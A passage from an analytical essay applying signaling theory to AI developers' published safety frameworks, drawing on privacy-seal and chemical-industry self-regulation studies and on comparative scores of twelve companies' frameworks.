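If every developer made the promise, receivers would learn nothing from it and would pay each developer 58. A careful developer would keep 38 after costs, but could get 40 by staying silent, even if receivers took silence as proof of carelessness, so careful developers withdraw. Once receivers realise that only careless developers still make the promise, it earns a careless developer 40 − 5 = 35. This is also less than the 40 from staying silent, so careless developers withdraw too. A stricter promise would not help unless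 developers were fined or otherwise penalised for breaking it.

Developers can keep making the promise if enough receivers are naive. Suppose 40% of receivers believe that any developer making the promise is careful and any other is careless, and the rest reason correctly. In one stable outcome, about 62% of careless developers make the promise and no careful developer does. A developer that makes it gets 100 from naive receivers and 40 from the others, for an average of 64, or 59 after subtracting 5 for making the promise. Silent developers also average 59, because the receivers who reason correctly prefer them, knowing that slightly more than half are careful. The promise now indicates carelessness, but careless developers still make it because naive receivers take it as a sign of care.

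If fewer than about 29% of receivers were naive, no careless developer would gain by making a promise that careful ones had abandoned. With 40% naive, there is also an equilibrium in which every developer makes the promise because the other receivers distrust silence. But those receivers would have little reason to distrust it, since silence saves a careful developer 20 and a careless one only 5.

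Economists have found related effects of naivety in other markets. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, studied senders, such as financial analysts, who inflate their recommendations because some investors believe whatever they hear. Sophisticated investors allow for the inflation and work out the truth, while credulous ones end up too optimistic. Ottaviani and Squintani (2006), in *Naive audience and communication bias*, also found that senders inflate their language when some receivers are naive, but that their messages carry more precise information than they would if everyone were sophisticated. In these models a better investment still gets a stronger recommendation, so a sophisticated investor can decode it. In the reversed case, careful developers say nothing, so a sophisticated audience has only their silence to interpret.

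This can happen even if receivers aren't permanently gullible. A customer who formed an opinion when only careful companies made such promises will keep trusting the promises until enough of them are visibly broken. That may take years if a promise applies only when a model fails a particular test and the public never sees the result. Shoppers who trust any seal on a website are in much the same position.

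### How AI assistance can sustain pooling

Pooling, where careful and careless developers publish the same framework, should break down if each added unit of strictness burdens careful developers less than careless ones. Theorists argue this using a criterion called *D1*, which is stronger than the intuitive criterion. Under D1, receivers attribute an unexpected signal to the type that would gain from sending it under the wider range of responses. They should therefore attribute a framework slightly stricter than the shared one to a careful developer, so careful developers will publish one.

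AI assistance can prevent that first small step. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) models applicants of high or low ability who want a favourable assessment. They can submit an "artifact" of any quality, such as a cover letter, and can also supply harder evidence, such as a supervised work trial, up to a limit set by the employer's capacity to run trials. Low-ability applicants need more effort than high-ability ones to write a better letter. A company sells AI assistance for a membership fee plus a charge for use, and employers cannot see who has bought it.

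The AI saves low-ability applicants more effort, so they start subscribing at a lower letter quality than high-ability applicants do. Suppose both types submit letters of exactly that lower quality. A low-ability applicant who has subscribed can improve the letter with very little extra effort, while a high-ability applicant who is still writing by hand has to do all the work of each improvement. A slightly better letter is then no evidence of ability, and D1 no longer implies that it came from the high type. High-ability applicants regain their advantage only at a much higher quality, after they too have subscribed or the AI has reached its limit. If full recognition isn't worth what it takes to reach that quality, they keep submitting the same letters as low-ability applicants.

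In one of Vaccari's numerical examples, 80% of applicants have high ability, and the AI company charges a membership fee but nothing for use. If the assessments of high- and low-ability applicants differ by 1, a high-ability applicant would gain 0.2 by being told apart from the low-ability ones. But this would take an extra 0.33 in effort, because the letter would have to be about fifteen times as demanding as the one everybody submits.

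The rest of the analysis closely follows the three regimes. All low-ability applicants join the pool only if the total cost of joining is no more than the prize multiplied by the share of high-ability applicants. This is the same boundary as the 18 in the developer example. If the cost is higher, some of them stay out, and the employer's estimate of the probability that someone who sends the shared signal has high ability equals the imitation cost divided by the prize. Vaccari also shows that partial pooling is the only equilibrium that passes D1 at some imitation costs, given the paper's restriction to a finite number of signals.

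Competition between AI companies can let employers identify high-ability applicants again. If at least two companies sell identical tools, there is an equilibrium in which they charge no membership fee and a usage fee equal to the cost of computing. High-ability applicants then have an advantage at every step, which sets them apart. This can use more resources than a monopoly under which employers can also tell applicants apart, because cheaper imitation forces high-ability applicants to submit better letters. Competition may also never arise, because a second company that expects this pricing would not expect to recover what it spent developing the tool.

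If employers can demand hard evidence that would cost a low-ability applicant as much as the prize, they are guaranteed to be able to tell high-ability applicants from low-ability ones, and nobody needs to buy AI assistance. Below that level, more capacity to demand evidence can make the types harder to tell apart. Vaccari constructs a market in which 95% of applicants have high ability. When employers can't demand any such evidence, the AI company does best by selling to high-ability applicants, and employers can tell the types apart. When an outside rule raises employers' capacity to 90% of the prize, high-ability applicants need much less from their letters and become poor customers. The company then redesigns its tool and its prices for low-ability applicants, who join the pool, and employers can no longer tell the types apart.

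Vaccari proves that this can happen, not that it usually does. The employers in the example would not pay for the extra capacity themselves if they foresaw the result. But a regulator could make that mistake by requiring more verification without considering how the sellers of compliance tools would react.

### From job applications to safety documents

Vaccari's model is about applicants, and its pricing results do not transfer easily to the largest AI developers, which have their own language models and pay no membership fee. Pooling in the model requires such a fee, because the fee leads weak applicants to use AI only above a certain quality. The cost of setting up automated report writing could have the same effect, since a company that had paid it could lengthen each report almost for free. Small companies that subscribe to compliance software more closely resemble the applicants.

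Cheap imitation is also more harmful among developers because a company can decide how careful to be, whereas applicants in the model cannot change their ability. In the example, a careful developer ends up 50 ahead of a careless one when copying costs 60 or more. When the copying cost k is below 60, the lead is k − 10, which is 15 at k = 25, 5 at k = 15 and zero at k = 10. Care has other benefits, such as fewer accidents, but if these don't cover its cost, cheaper copying will reduce the number of careful developers as well as hide which ones they are.

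The problem of judging a document without knowing how its author produced it does carry over. Two groups of researchers have studied this problem on Freelancer.com, where people bid for short jobs. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) found that before language models spread, tailoring a proposal to the job one standard deviation better improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting their bid by $26. Tailoring took effort, and it predicted whether the worker would complete the job. After language models spread, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted completion. When the researchers simulated the earlier market without this signal, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often.

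In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the website's launch of its own tool for writing cover letters. The tool helped the weaker writers most, as Vaccari assumes. The correlation between tailoring a letter and getting a reply fell by 52%, and it fell further among experienced employers than among inexperienced ones. Employers gave more weight to workers' records on the site, which favours established workers over newcomers. Buyers of AI systems could likewise turn to developers' track records. But serious AI accidents may be too rare to reveal much about any one company, whereas a freelancer's record grows with every finished job.

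Scientific papers, like safety frameworks, are long technical documents, which makes them a closer comparison than cover letters. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints, papers that researchers post before peer review. More complex prose was associated with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference among papers written without AI, but a lower chance among papers that showed signs of AI assistance. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal. The study detects AI use imperfectly, from abstracts alone, and cannot establish what caused the pattern. Its data end in June 2024, so they reflect much weaker models than today's. But the results suggest that polish can change from a good sign to a bad one without a long period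 in between when readers ignore it.

Engineers are already automating safety documents such as *assurance cases*, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or secure. *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (2026) notes that researchers have prompted GPT-4 to generate these cases in a standard notation, and *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (2026) applies AI agents to cases for the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act. Neither project is meant to deceive anyone, and a careful company could save time on paperwork with such tools, but a careless one could use them to describe a review process it does not have.

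How far this lowers k depends on what receivers check. Most of the original cost of 80 was for staff, tests and delayed launches. If writing accounts for 10 and receivers can verify the rest, AI cannot reduce k below 70, and the framework still separates the types. If receivers never verified anything, k was already low before language models existed. AI makes the most difference between these two cases, when receivers cannot check the work but used to rely on the difficulty of describing it convincingly. For example, writing a plausible account of how a team tested whether a model could help with biological weapons once required someone who knew how to run the test. A language model can now supply much of that detail.

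AI may also make checking easier. Assurance cases can run to several hundred pages, and *LLMs as Judges* (2025) proposes using language models to review them automatically. Such a reviewer could find contradictions and missing evidence that a tired official would overlook, so careless developers would have to work harder to imitate careful ones. But they can run the same reviewer on their drafts and correct whatever it finds before publishing. The document alone also cannot establish whether the tests it describes took place. Confirming that requires access to something the developer did not write, such as the original test records or the model.

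## Two older schemes in which imitation was cheap

Two older schemes let companies signal good conduct that outsiders could not see. One put privacy seals on websites, and the other committed American chemical companies to a code of safe practice. A careless company could meet most of the requirements of either. When researchers later measured the companies' conduct, members of both schemes did worse than non-members on the main measures.

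### TRUSTe's privacy seals

TRUSTe was the best-known issuer of privacy seals in the early years of online shopping. Websites paid up to $7,999 a year to show its logo on their registration and checkout pages. Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (2009) reports that TRUSTe at first required only that a site have a privacy policy, and later relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments.

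Edelman applied the Bayesian test to the seal by asking whether trustworthy sites obtained it more often than untrustworthy ones. To measure trustworthiness independently of TRUSTe, he used data from SiteAdvisor, a company that rated websites for consumers. SiteAdvisor's software visited sites automatically, entered a new email address in each form it found, and counted the messages that followed. It also downloaded the programs a site offered, installed them on virtual computers, and scanned for spyware, software that secretly tracks users. Edelman, who disclosed in the paper that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, compared its ratings with the certifiers' member lists for more than 500,000 popular sites.

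| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

About 17 in 10,000 trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 38 in 10,000 untrustworthy ones. A visitor who saw the seal should therefore have more than halved their odds that the site was trustworthy, although the great majority of certified sites were trustworthy.

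The gap is too large to attribute to chance, but TRUSTe's customers might have run more complicated sites, which would have given the software more to flag. Edelman controlled for traffic and the type of web address, then looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms. Among these, the link between the seal and untrustworthiness was about half as strong as in the raw comparison, though still statistically significant. The kind of site TRUSTe attracted thus seems to explain only part of the gap.

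BBBOnLine, run by the Better Business Bureau, was stricter. Applicants had to belong to a local bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Edelman concludes that its seal had some positive value, but the evidence is weak. It rests on three untrustworthy sites where about seven would be expected, and the difference is not statistically significant. Among the more complicated sites, the estimate is in the opposite direction. The seal also attracted few customers. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 certificates, had a backlog of applications, and later closed the programme to new applicants.

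An untrustworthy site had little reason to fear losing its TRUSTe seal. TRUSTe had received 3,416 user complaints since January 2003, and Edelman found that it had not required any member to change its operations or privacy practices as a result. None of the complaints led to an on-site audit or the loss of a seal.

A site could also qualify without behaving well. Maxmoolah, a certified site that offered "free" gifts, had a privacy policy that allowed it to share users' email addresses. SiteAdvisor gave it an address and received 485 messages a week. A site like this loses very little by disclosing what it does if few users read the policy.

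### TRUSTe's reply and the federal settlement

TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early version of the study in a blog post, writing that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful applicant had to change something first. These figures do not refute the study, because TRUSTe did not show that the applicants it turned away were the untrustworthy ones. Required changes also distinguish trustworthy sites from untrustworthy ones only if making them is harder for the untrustworthy sites.

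TRUSTe's better argument was that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy. A site can honour its privacy policy and still send a lot of junk mail, so Edelman's results do not show that certified sites broke TRUSTe's rules. But users had reason to read more into a logo with "trust" in its name, and TRUSTe's marketing quoted a customer who said that the seal "built confidence" among visitors. TRUSTe also wrote that it would "err on the side of rating companies as trustworthy", which meant accepting some imitators.

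The reply also dealt with four certified sites that Edelman had named. Two, including Maxmoolah, had left the programme. TRUSTe had listed a third by mistake, and the fourth would have to submit its software for a new kind of review. Edelman answered in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that Maxmoolah had held its certificate for more than 13 months and that some mistaken listings had stayed up for at least 17. In a comment under the reply, someone writing on TRUSTe's behalf said that some companies were no longer in the programme because Edelman, an outside researcher, had pointed them out.

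In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged, on separate evidence, that TRUSTe had failed to carry out more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it promised between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe settled without admitting wrongdoing and said that it had done most of its reviews. The final order, which the FTC approved in March 2015, required TRUSTe to pay $200,000 and barred it from misrepresenting how it certified companies. The payment comes to less than $200 for each review allegedly missed, so it would have done little to deter a certifier that charged some customers thousands of dollars a year.

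### Why the seal kept its value

If users had known all this, they would have ignored the seal and no site would have paid for it. Edelman suggests that some users may have naively trusted any seal they saw, and that others may have been slow to learn, judging the seal by the sites that had carried it in the past. TRUSTe's founders were reputable companies that hoped private certification would spare them from federal privacy rules. Their reputation could have made the seal worth buying for less reputable sites that came later.

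If users were slow learners, the quality of certified sites should have started high and fallen gradually. Naivety alone gives no reason to expect this. Edelman found no untrustworthy sites among TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998. The share was 1.8% of 1,467 members in January 2000 and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. (The last figure is below 5.4% apparently because it covers all members, including those too obscure for the list of popular sites.)

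But Edelman had no record of the sites' behavior in earlier years and rated former members by their conduct at the time of the study. The early lists would look better than they were if bad sites had since reformed, and worse if good sites had since turned bad. The study also did not measure what users believed. The decline is therefore consistent with slow learning but does not establish it.

There is better evidence that the seal remained profitable. Companies could test it by showing it to a random half of their visitors and comparing registrations, and hundreds of companies renewed their certification year after year. Edelman also cites research finding that, on comparison-shopping sites, merchants with seals could charge more without losing customers. Regulators were also an audience for the seal. In 1999 the FTC endorsed private certification as an alternative to comprehensive regulation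 of online privacy, as TRUSTe's founders had wanted.

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry's scheme looked more demanding on paper. In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed at least 3,000 people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The main American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of ten principles and six codes that contained more than 100 management practices. Every member had to adopt it.

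King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that the codes specified what procedures companies had to have but not what results they had to achieve. For example, a company had to work at reducing waste, but it set its own target and could have met the requirement by using less office paper. Companies assessed their own progress each year, and the association had never expelled one for falling short.

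King and Lenox followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Federal law required the facilities to report their releases of toxic chemicals. The researchers weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they were, so that a pound of a highly toxic chemical such as arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then scored each facility by how far its emissions were above or below what they estimated was normal for its size and line of business.

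Companies that were dirty for their size and sector were more likely to be members when the scheme began. Most of them already belonged to the trade association and received the new label automatically, so this was not quite a case of careless companies copying a signal. King and Lenox did not find that dirty companies rushed to join afterwards, although those that joined later were also somewhat dirtier than those that stayed out. Membership was therefore a sign of higher emissions, and the effect for an outsider was much the same as if careless companies had copied the signal.

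Members also improved more slowly than non-members relative to their sector. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, but that test relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. They also compared how fast total toxic emissions fell before and after 1990. The yearly decline sped up by about 11 percentage points for non-members and only about 2 for members, a difference that remained significant in the stricter test. King and Lenox suggest that the scheme may have shifted public pressure onto non-members. They also warn that members may have reported their emissions more fully, but none of their tests showed members improving faster.

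Membership may have reduced accidents, however. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69%. To separate the effect of membership from the kind of company that joined, they used regulatory pressure over pollution, which made companies more likely to join but which they assumed did not otherwise affect accidents. That assumption could be wrong if regulatory pressure makes managers more careful in general. Matching members with similar non-members gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

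If even the smaller figure is right, Responsible Care did some good. Membership could still be a poor signal, though, if the scheme attracted companies that were worse to begin with.

### When outside certification became compulsory

The industry did change the scheme. When the student newspaper Duke Chronicle (2002) reported the findings on pollution, the industry responded that a modernized management system had replaced the old codes. According to an early conference paper by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), from 2005 every member had to have independent firms audit its headquarters and a sample of its facilities. The first round was due by the end of 2007, with renewal every three years. The auditors checked that a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, but did not hold it to any particular level of emissions.

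In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, Andrew King credits the industry with responding constructively. He cites 2005 research that found members were more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste. That research appeared before the first round of audits was complete.

Later studies of the audits are less encouraging. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019), the published version of the conference paper, used data from 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. These results do not rule out a small benefit,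 but they are what one would expect if a company can pass the audit by documenting its procedures without reducing its emissions or accidents.

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear companies set up after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The institute twice gave the federal regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. Nuclear operators therefore had much more to lose from a bad inspection than chemical companies did.

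### What chemical companies gained

Responsible Care has lasted for more than 35 years. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo outside audits and that members' hazardous air pollution has fallen by 6% since 2017. Without a figure for non-members, we can't tell from that fall whether membership is a good sign of a careful company.

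Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, offer an explanation for the scheme's survival that would hold even if nobody mistook dirty companies for clean ones. They examined how 92 chemical accidents between 1980 and 2000 affected the share prices of other companies in the industry. Before Bhopal, the average accident cost other companies in the same line of business about 0.3% of their value. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, it cost them about 1.1%, and afterwards the loss was negligible.

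Members and non-members benefited equally. If investors had taken membership as evidence of care, an accident at another company should have hurt members less than non-members, but Barnett and King found no such difference. The harm to other companies depended instead on whether the company that had the accident was a member. Barnett and King suggest that members' plant tours, contact with local officials and coordinated emergency response reassured people that one company's accident did not reveal a wider danger. They did not measure this outreach directly, so something else that changed around 1990 could have contributed. They found no sign, though, that investors were merely forgetting Bhopal.

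An entire industry can therefore benefit from maintaining a pooled signal. It is less clear why individual companies paid for a benefit that non-members also received. Some accounts suggest large chemical companies pressed their suppliers to take part, but Barnett and King note that the evidence is anecdotal.

### What carries over to AI

AI developers may also share a reputation. If an accident at one company would bring regulation or public anger on all of them, careful developers have a reason to sign a joint pledge with careless ones, and the pledge may calm investors without helping them tell the companies apart. The history of Responsible Care also suggests checking who decides what counts as a bad result under a safety framework. Responsible Care's codes left each chemical company to set its own target, and a framework has the same gap if it requires tests and reviews but lets the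 company define a bad result afterwards.

People could take longer to learn which signals of care are unreliable in AI than they did on the web, because serious AI accidents may be rare. A person who trusted the wrong certified website might receive hundreds of junk messages within a week, yet websites kept buying the seal for years.

The largest difference is that researchers could eventually measure what the seals and codes were supposed to indicate. SiteAdvisor could test a website without its owner's help, and chemical plants had to report their emissions by law. Even so, King and Lenox warned that in many industries a study like theirs "would be almost impossible". Outsiders can test a released AI model much as SiteAdvisor tested websites, for example by counting how often it gives dangerous instructions. But they can't learn from such tests whether the developer ignored a warning before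 the launch, or how the model would behave in a situation nobody has tried.

Both studies also had many companies to compare. With 924 certified sites, Edelman could detect that the untrustworthy share was about twice as high with a seal, at 5.4% rather than 2.5%. Among a dozen leading AI developers, no one could detect a difference of that size even with a perfect measure of care, and if all of them had published frameworks, there would be no comparison group.

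## What published safety frameworks commit a developer to

There are too few AI developers for a statistical comparison, but outsiders can read their safety frameworks and ask how much each clause would burden a careless developer. Any company can write that it takes dangerous capabilities seriously, but promising to publish a report on them every six months is riskier because readers will notice if no report appears.

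### From one policy to twelve

METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI models, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Days later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

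METR identifies nine elements that recur in these documents. All twelve companies describe safeguards for released models, arrangements for accountability, and a way of updating the framework. Eleven cover the security of their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without any safeguards. Nine define *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which a model needs stronger protection, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. Nine explain when they will test their models, and nine set conditions for holding back a release. Eight set conditions for halting development, and seven intend to test models in a way that draws out their full abilities.

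These counts record whether a framework covers a topic, not how firmly it binds the company. The elements that all twelve share are easy to write in general terms, and an update clause even benefits the company, because it lets it change the rest of the framework.

### Sixty-five criteria

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, tried to measure how much the twelve documents commit each company to. The researchers worked at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, and revised their study in March 2026. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, grouped into four equally weighted dimensions. *Risk identification* covers which dangers a company looks for. *Risk analysis and evaluation* covers how much risk it will accept and which test results would show that a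 model exceeds that level. *Risk treatment* covers safeguards, and *risk governance* covers who makes decisions and who checks them.

A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention and 100% on one it met to the highest possible standard. "We may consider" scored lower than "we will". The table lists each framework's results alongside the number of METR's nine elements it contains.

| Company | METR elements | Overall score | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance |
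|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 9 | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| G42 | 9 | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 9 | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% |
| Microsoft | 9 | 18% | 7% | 13% | 28% | 24% |
| Amazon | 8 | 18% | 11% | 16% | 23% | 22% |
| xAI | 6 | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 5 | 16% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% |
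| Magic | 7 | 11% | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% |
| Naver | 5 | 10% | 7% | 7% | 8% | 17% |
| Cohere | 4 | 8% | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% |
| Median | | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best clause from each | | 51% | 47% | 28% | 54% | 75% |

Six frameworks contain all nine elements, yet their overall scores range from 18% to 34%. A framework can include an element and still score low on it, as the timing of tests shows. METR counts nine frameworks that address timing, but seven of the twelve scored 10% or less for how often the company would test, so at least four companies discuss timing without committing to a regular schedule.

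Analysis and evaluation was the weakest dimension. No company stated the risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity, and all scored below 25% for defining an acceptable level of risk. Eight scored zero for looking for unidentified kinds of danger, and the other four scored 10%. The median score for measures against loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human direction, was 6%. All twelve scored zero for promising to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

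Stelling and colleagues describe their criteria as aspirational and think low scores may be natural in such a young field. But they calculated that a company would score 51% if it adopted the best clause any of the twelve had written on each criterion. The median company would gain 33 percentage points, Cohere 43 and Anthropic 17. The largest gap was in governance, where companies can borrow risk committees and internal auditors from banking or nuclear power. The best clauses on analysis scored only 28%, perhaps because nobody has yet worked out good methods.

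Stelling and colleagues take the 51% as a sign that companies could do much better. It is also a sign of how easy imitation could be. A company with no testing staff could copy the best clauses into one document and score one and a half times as high as Anthropic, without changing its practices. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five that the study counts as leading developers. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the leaders could learn from these companies, or that these companies find ambitious text easier to publish because they face less pressure to act on it.

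The study comes with more than 100,000 words of reasoning and suggestions for improvement. These would help a careless company raise its score as well as helping a careful one find gaps in its plans.

### What the scores measure

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the scores measure what a company writes in its framework rather than what it does. Their example is xAI, which committed to sharing test results and then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document where such results normally appear. A company that tests thoroughly and writes little would score worse than one that does the opposite. A framework also earns credit for having a threshold even if it is too high to catch anything, and for promising an audit even if the auditor lacks the expertise to do it well.

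Small differences in score mean little. Meta came one point ahead of Google DeepMind because its commitments were more explicit. AI Lab Watch, a website that also considers companies' other safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The two ratings measure different things, but a customer who ranked the companies by their frameworks alone would reverse AI Lab Watch's order. SaferAI also disclosed that it helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since replaced the graded versions of their frameworks.

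A company can score low without being careless. Detailed commitments can create legal liability, so a company that takes its promises seriously has a reason to make fewer of them. Researchers would need to compare the documents with what the companies do to find out whether high scores go with careful conduct. Stelling and colleagues leave that comparison to future work.

### Which clauses are expensive to copy

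A clause makes careful developers harder to imitate only if a careless developer that published it would have to change its conduct or risk exposure. Numerical thresholds can help because they leave less room for argument. In the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model crosses the threshold for automating AI research if it could replace all the company's researchers at no more than five times their cost. Anthropic will also treat the threshold as crossed if it sees or expects "double the rate of progress" in AI, with automation as a plausible cause. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated in April, has a concrete threshold for automating a research team's work, but its threshold for faster progress is "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates". A careless company could deny almost indefinitely that an acceleration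 was substantial.

The number constrains Anthropic less than it appears to, because Anthropic does the measuring itself, with information that outsiders lack. The company has revised this threshold twice since February 2026 and concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A company can also choose a number so high that it never takes effect. Outsiders could more easily check a limit on the success rate of *jailbreaks* (attempts to get around a model's safeguards), since they can try some themselves. Stelling and colleagues found no such limit in any of the twelve frameworks.

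Frameworks also differ in whether they identify who makes decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer approve each risk assessment, then send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Google DeepMind leaves release approval to "the appropriate governance function", which it does not identify. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the framework's new governance section "thin". However, a careless company can easily create a title and give it to someone who never objects. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives an advisory group a detailed role in reviewing risks, which Stelling and colleagues scored at 90%, but the company's leaders can make decisions without the group.

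Clauses that let more people see the evidence are harder for a careless company to adopt. Anthropic promises to share unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees and to accept anonymous complaints that it has broken its policy. It also promises not to use contracts to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. A careless company that did this would give hundreds of people the means to expose it. A careful company has less to fear from its staff, so these clauses come closer to meeting the single-crossing condition, which requires a signal to be harder for careless companies to send than for careful ones.

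A fixed schedule can also expose a careless developer if the results are public. Anthropic writes, "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months", so anyone can notice if a report is late. Google DeepMind commits to assessing a new frontier model before its first outside release, with an exception for low-risk releases, but otherwise conducts risk management "as appropriate". A careless company could still publish empty reports on time, but it would have to keep doing so, and critics and its own staff could compare each one with the facts.

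A schedule for private tests is a much weaker commitment, because outsiders cannot see whether the tests take place. Naver's framework scored 10% overall but 90% for its promise to test every three months or whenever performance rises sixfold. Strict schedules can also burden careful companies. Anthropic dropped a three-month testing interval in 2024, explaining that it forced staff to prioritize frequent tests over better ones.

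The value of outside review depends on what the reviewers examine. About once a year, Anthropic will commission a review that will "focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Audits of American chemical companies under Responsible Care were limited in much the same way. Anthropic's framework requires a full outside review of a risk report in only two cases. Either the model has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public version of the report leaves out important information, or the trust asks for a review. In such a review, reviewers who publish their findings could criticise the company freely if they kept confidential information secret. All twelve frameworks in the Stelling study scored zero on the criterion for a promise close to this one.

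Many other clauses describe what a developer "may" do. For example, xAI "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if it judges the risk unjustifiable. No conduct could break this promise, so a careless company can make it without changing what it does. Careful companies also have reason to use the word when they don't know which measures will work, so not every "may" is evidence of carelessness.

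### Clauses about competitors

Some frameworks let a company weaken its safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen frameworks published by October 2025 explicitly or implicitly provide for comparing risk with competitors' models. The six are from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, though Microsoft's and Amazon's wording only suggests that rival models could affect their assessments.

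The reasoning behind such clauses is that refusing to help a terrorist may protect nobody if another model already provides that help. A company that delays a launch to strengthen its safeguards would then lose business without making anyone safer. Google DeepMind applies this argument to its own releases, which it expects to add little risk "if other models are similarly capable and have few mitigations".

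Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can judge when this is true. A company would have to know how capable and how well protected the rival's model is, yet Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards while still unsure whether its own model had crossed the relevant threshold. Even if the comparison were correct, the terrorist might not know about the weaker model, might find it hard to switch, or might do more damage with two models than with one. The argument is weaker still for accidents, because a second chatbot that gives the same dangerous medical advice as the first harms additional people. Williams and colleagues remark that an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to let it cut safety measures on the grounds that a competitor had caused more deaths.

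They also warn that the least responsible company could set the standard for everyone, or that each company might add a small amount of risk that looks acceptable by itself while the total grows unnoticed.

Competitor clauses also lower the cost of imitating a framework. In the worked example, copying a framework costs a careless developer 80. Suppose 60 of this comes from delayed launches, and a competitor clause lets the company skip half of the delays. The imitation cost then falls to 50, which is below the prize of 60. About 9% of careless developers publish, and receivers' belief that a publisher is careful falls from 1 to 0.83. If the clause let the company skip 90% of the delays, the imitation cost would be 26 and the belief about 0.43.

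Removing the clause might not help. A careful company expects to keep its promises and to lose business when a rival ignores the same danger, so it may refuse to promise anything without an exception. A better remedy is to make the exception harder to abuse. OpenAI allows itself to lower its safeguards only if it has rigorously confirmed what the rival did and judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and provide evidence that they are. A careless company that lowered its safeguards without announcing it would violate this clause. Google DeepMind's clause does not require a comparable announcement.

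In earlier versions of its framework, Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It does promise to delay a highly capable model if Anthropic is clearly in the lead, or if all its competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. When a decision to go ahead relies heavily on comparisons with rivals, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report. These conditions are public, but outsiders would struggle to tell whether they apply, because Anthropic judges whether it is in the lead and how strong its competitors' measures are.

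### Can experts sort the developers?

A framework contains much more information than a signature on a pledge, so a model in which companies either publish or stay silent may seem too crude. Perhaps careless companies can fool casual readers but not experts, who can tell a serious plan from an imitation.

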